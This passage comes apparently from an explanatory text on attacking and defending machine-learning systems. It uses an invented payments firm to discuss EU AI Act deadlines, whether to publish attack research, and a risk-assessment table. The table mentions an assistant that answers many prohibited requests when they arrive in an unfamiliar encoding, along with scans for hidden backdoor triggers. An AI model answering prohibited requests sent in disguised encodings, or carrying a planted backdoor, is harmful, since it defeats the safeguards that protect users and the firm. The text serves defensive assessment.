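The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. The payments firm may not have to comply on either date, because the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and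 an ordinary customer-service assistant isn't on the list. The firm can still use the attacks named in Article 15 as a checklist.

### Should researchers publish how models extrapolate?

Athalye and colleagues consider releasing the source code and a trained model perhaps the most useful way to let other people test claims about a defence. Only four of the defences they studied had complete code available, so they rebuilt the defences themselves and published the results along with their attacks. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, as is usual in computer security. A defence that depends on secrecy can fail as soon as somebody leaks the details.

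The same information helps attackers choose a target and a method. Yang and colleagues describe their attack as simple, highly effective and dangerous in the wrong hands, and had no reliable defence to offer. They released the code anyway to help others develop one, and asked people not to misuse it, though that request is unlikely to deter a criminal. Deniz and colleagues accept that their public rankings could help attackers decide which models to attack first, but judge that the benefit to defenders outweighs this risk, partly because their tests were already public.

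None of these researchers measured how much publication helps attackers or defenders. Davies's team broke one model in minutes with an attack that was already public, which hints that publication helps attackers. But the model that took hours also had better protection, so publication alone doesn't explain the difference.

Publishing a general result, such as the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks, helps every firm that uses these networks. Publishing a list of the fields that lower one firm's fraud scores fastest would mainly help people who want to defraud that firm. The payments firm could therefore publish its test methods and overall failure rates, but share the successful attack inputs only with people who can fix the problem. A company that runs its own model can repair it and then release the details. This is harder with downloadable weights, because the publisher can't update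 the copies that other firms already have.

### The payments firm's assessment

The figures below are invented, and some come from earlier examples. They describe the finished system, with its detector and limits switched on.

| Subject | Measured | Assumed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scorer: chosen payments | 4 of 30 adaptive searches, with 2,000 queries each, found an approved fraudulent payment of over $500 (13%; plausible range 4% to 31%) | Fraudsters don't have the weights and can't change an account's age | Whether longer searches, or practice on a better substitute, would succeed more often |
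| Fraud scorer: training records | No near-identical payments with conflicting labels | Nearly all undisputed payments are legitimate | Which odd but undisputed payments came from fraudsters |
| Losses from new accounts | In tests, the software stopped every attempt to send more than $500 a day from one account | No fraudster controls more than 20 such accounts | How many accounts a fraudster really controls |
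| Assistant: prohibited requests | Answers 1% of the requests it understands in Welsh, but 40% in an encoding withheld from its training | The harmless twins show how many requests it understands | Its response to untested forms and combinations |
| Assistant: vendor's conversations | No unwanted behaviour in 15,000 replies covering 50 dates, places and formats | The questions would reveal anything worth planting | Triggers outside those 50 |
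| Assistant: downloaded weights | A trigger scan found nothing before or after fine-tuning | The publisher is honest and the file is genuine | Backdoors whose triggers never appeared in the training data |

The scorer doesn't meet the 10% claim proposed above, so the firm has to rely on its spending limits. The cap of $10,000 a day on losses from new accounts depends on the assumption of 20 accounts. With 50, it would be $25,000. Older accounts need their own limit because fraudsters can take them over.

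The firm should reject encoded messages to the assistant for now, since honest customers have little reason to send them. The head of fraud should sign the "assumed" column, because nobody has tested those statements and the firm will lose money if they are wrong. The assessment expires when the firm retrains either model or changes a vendor or a limit.
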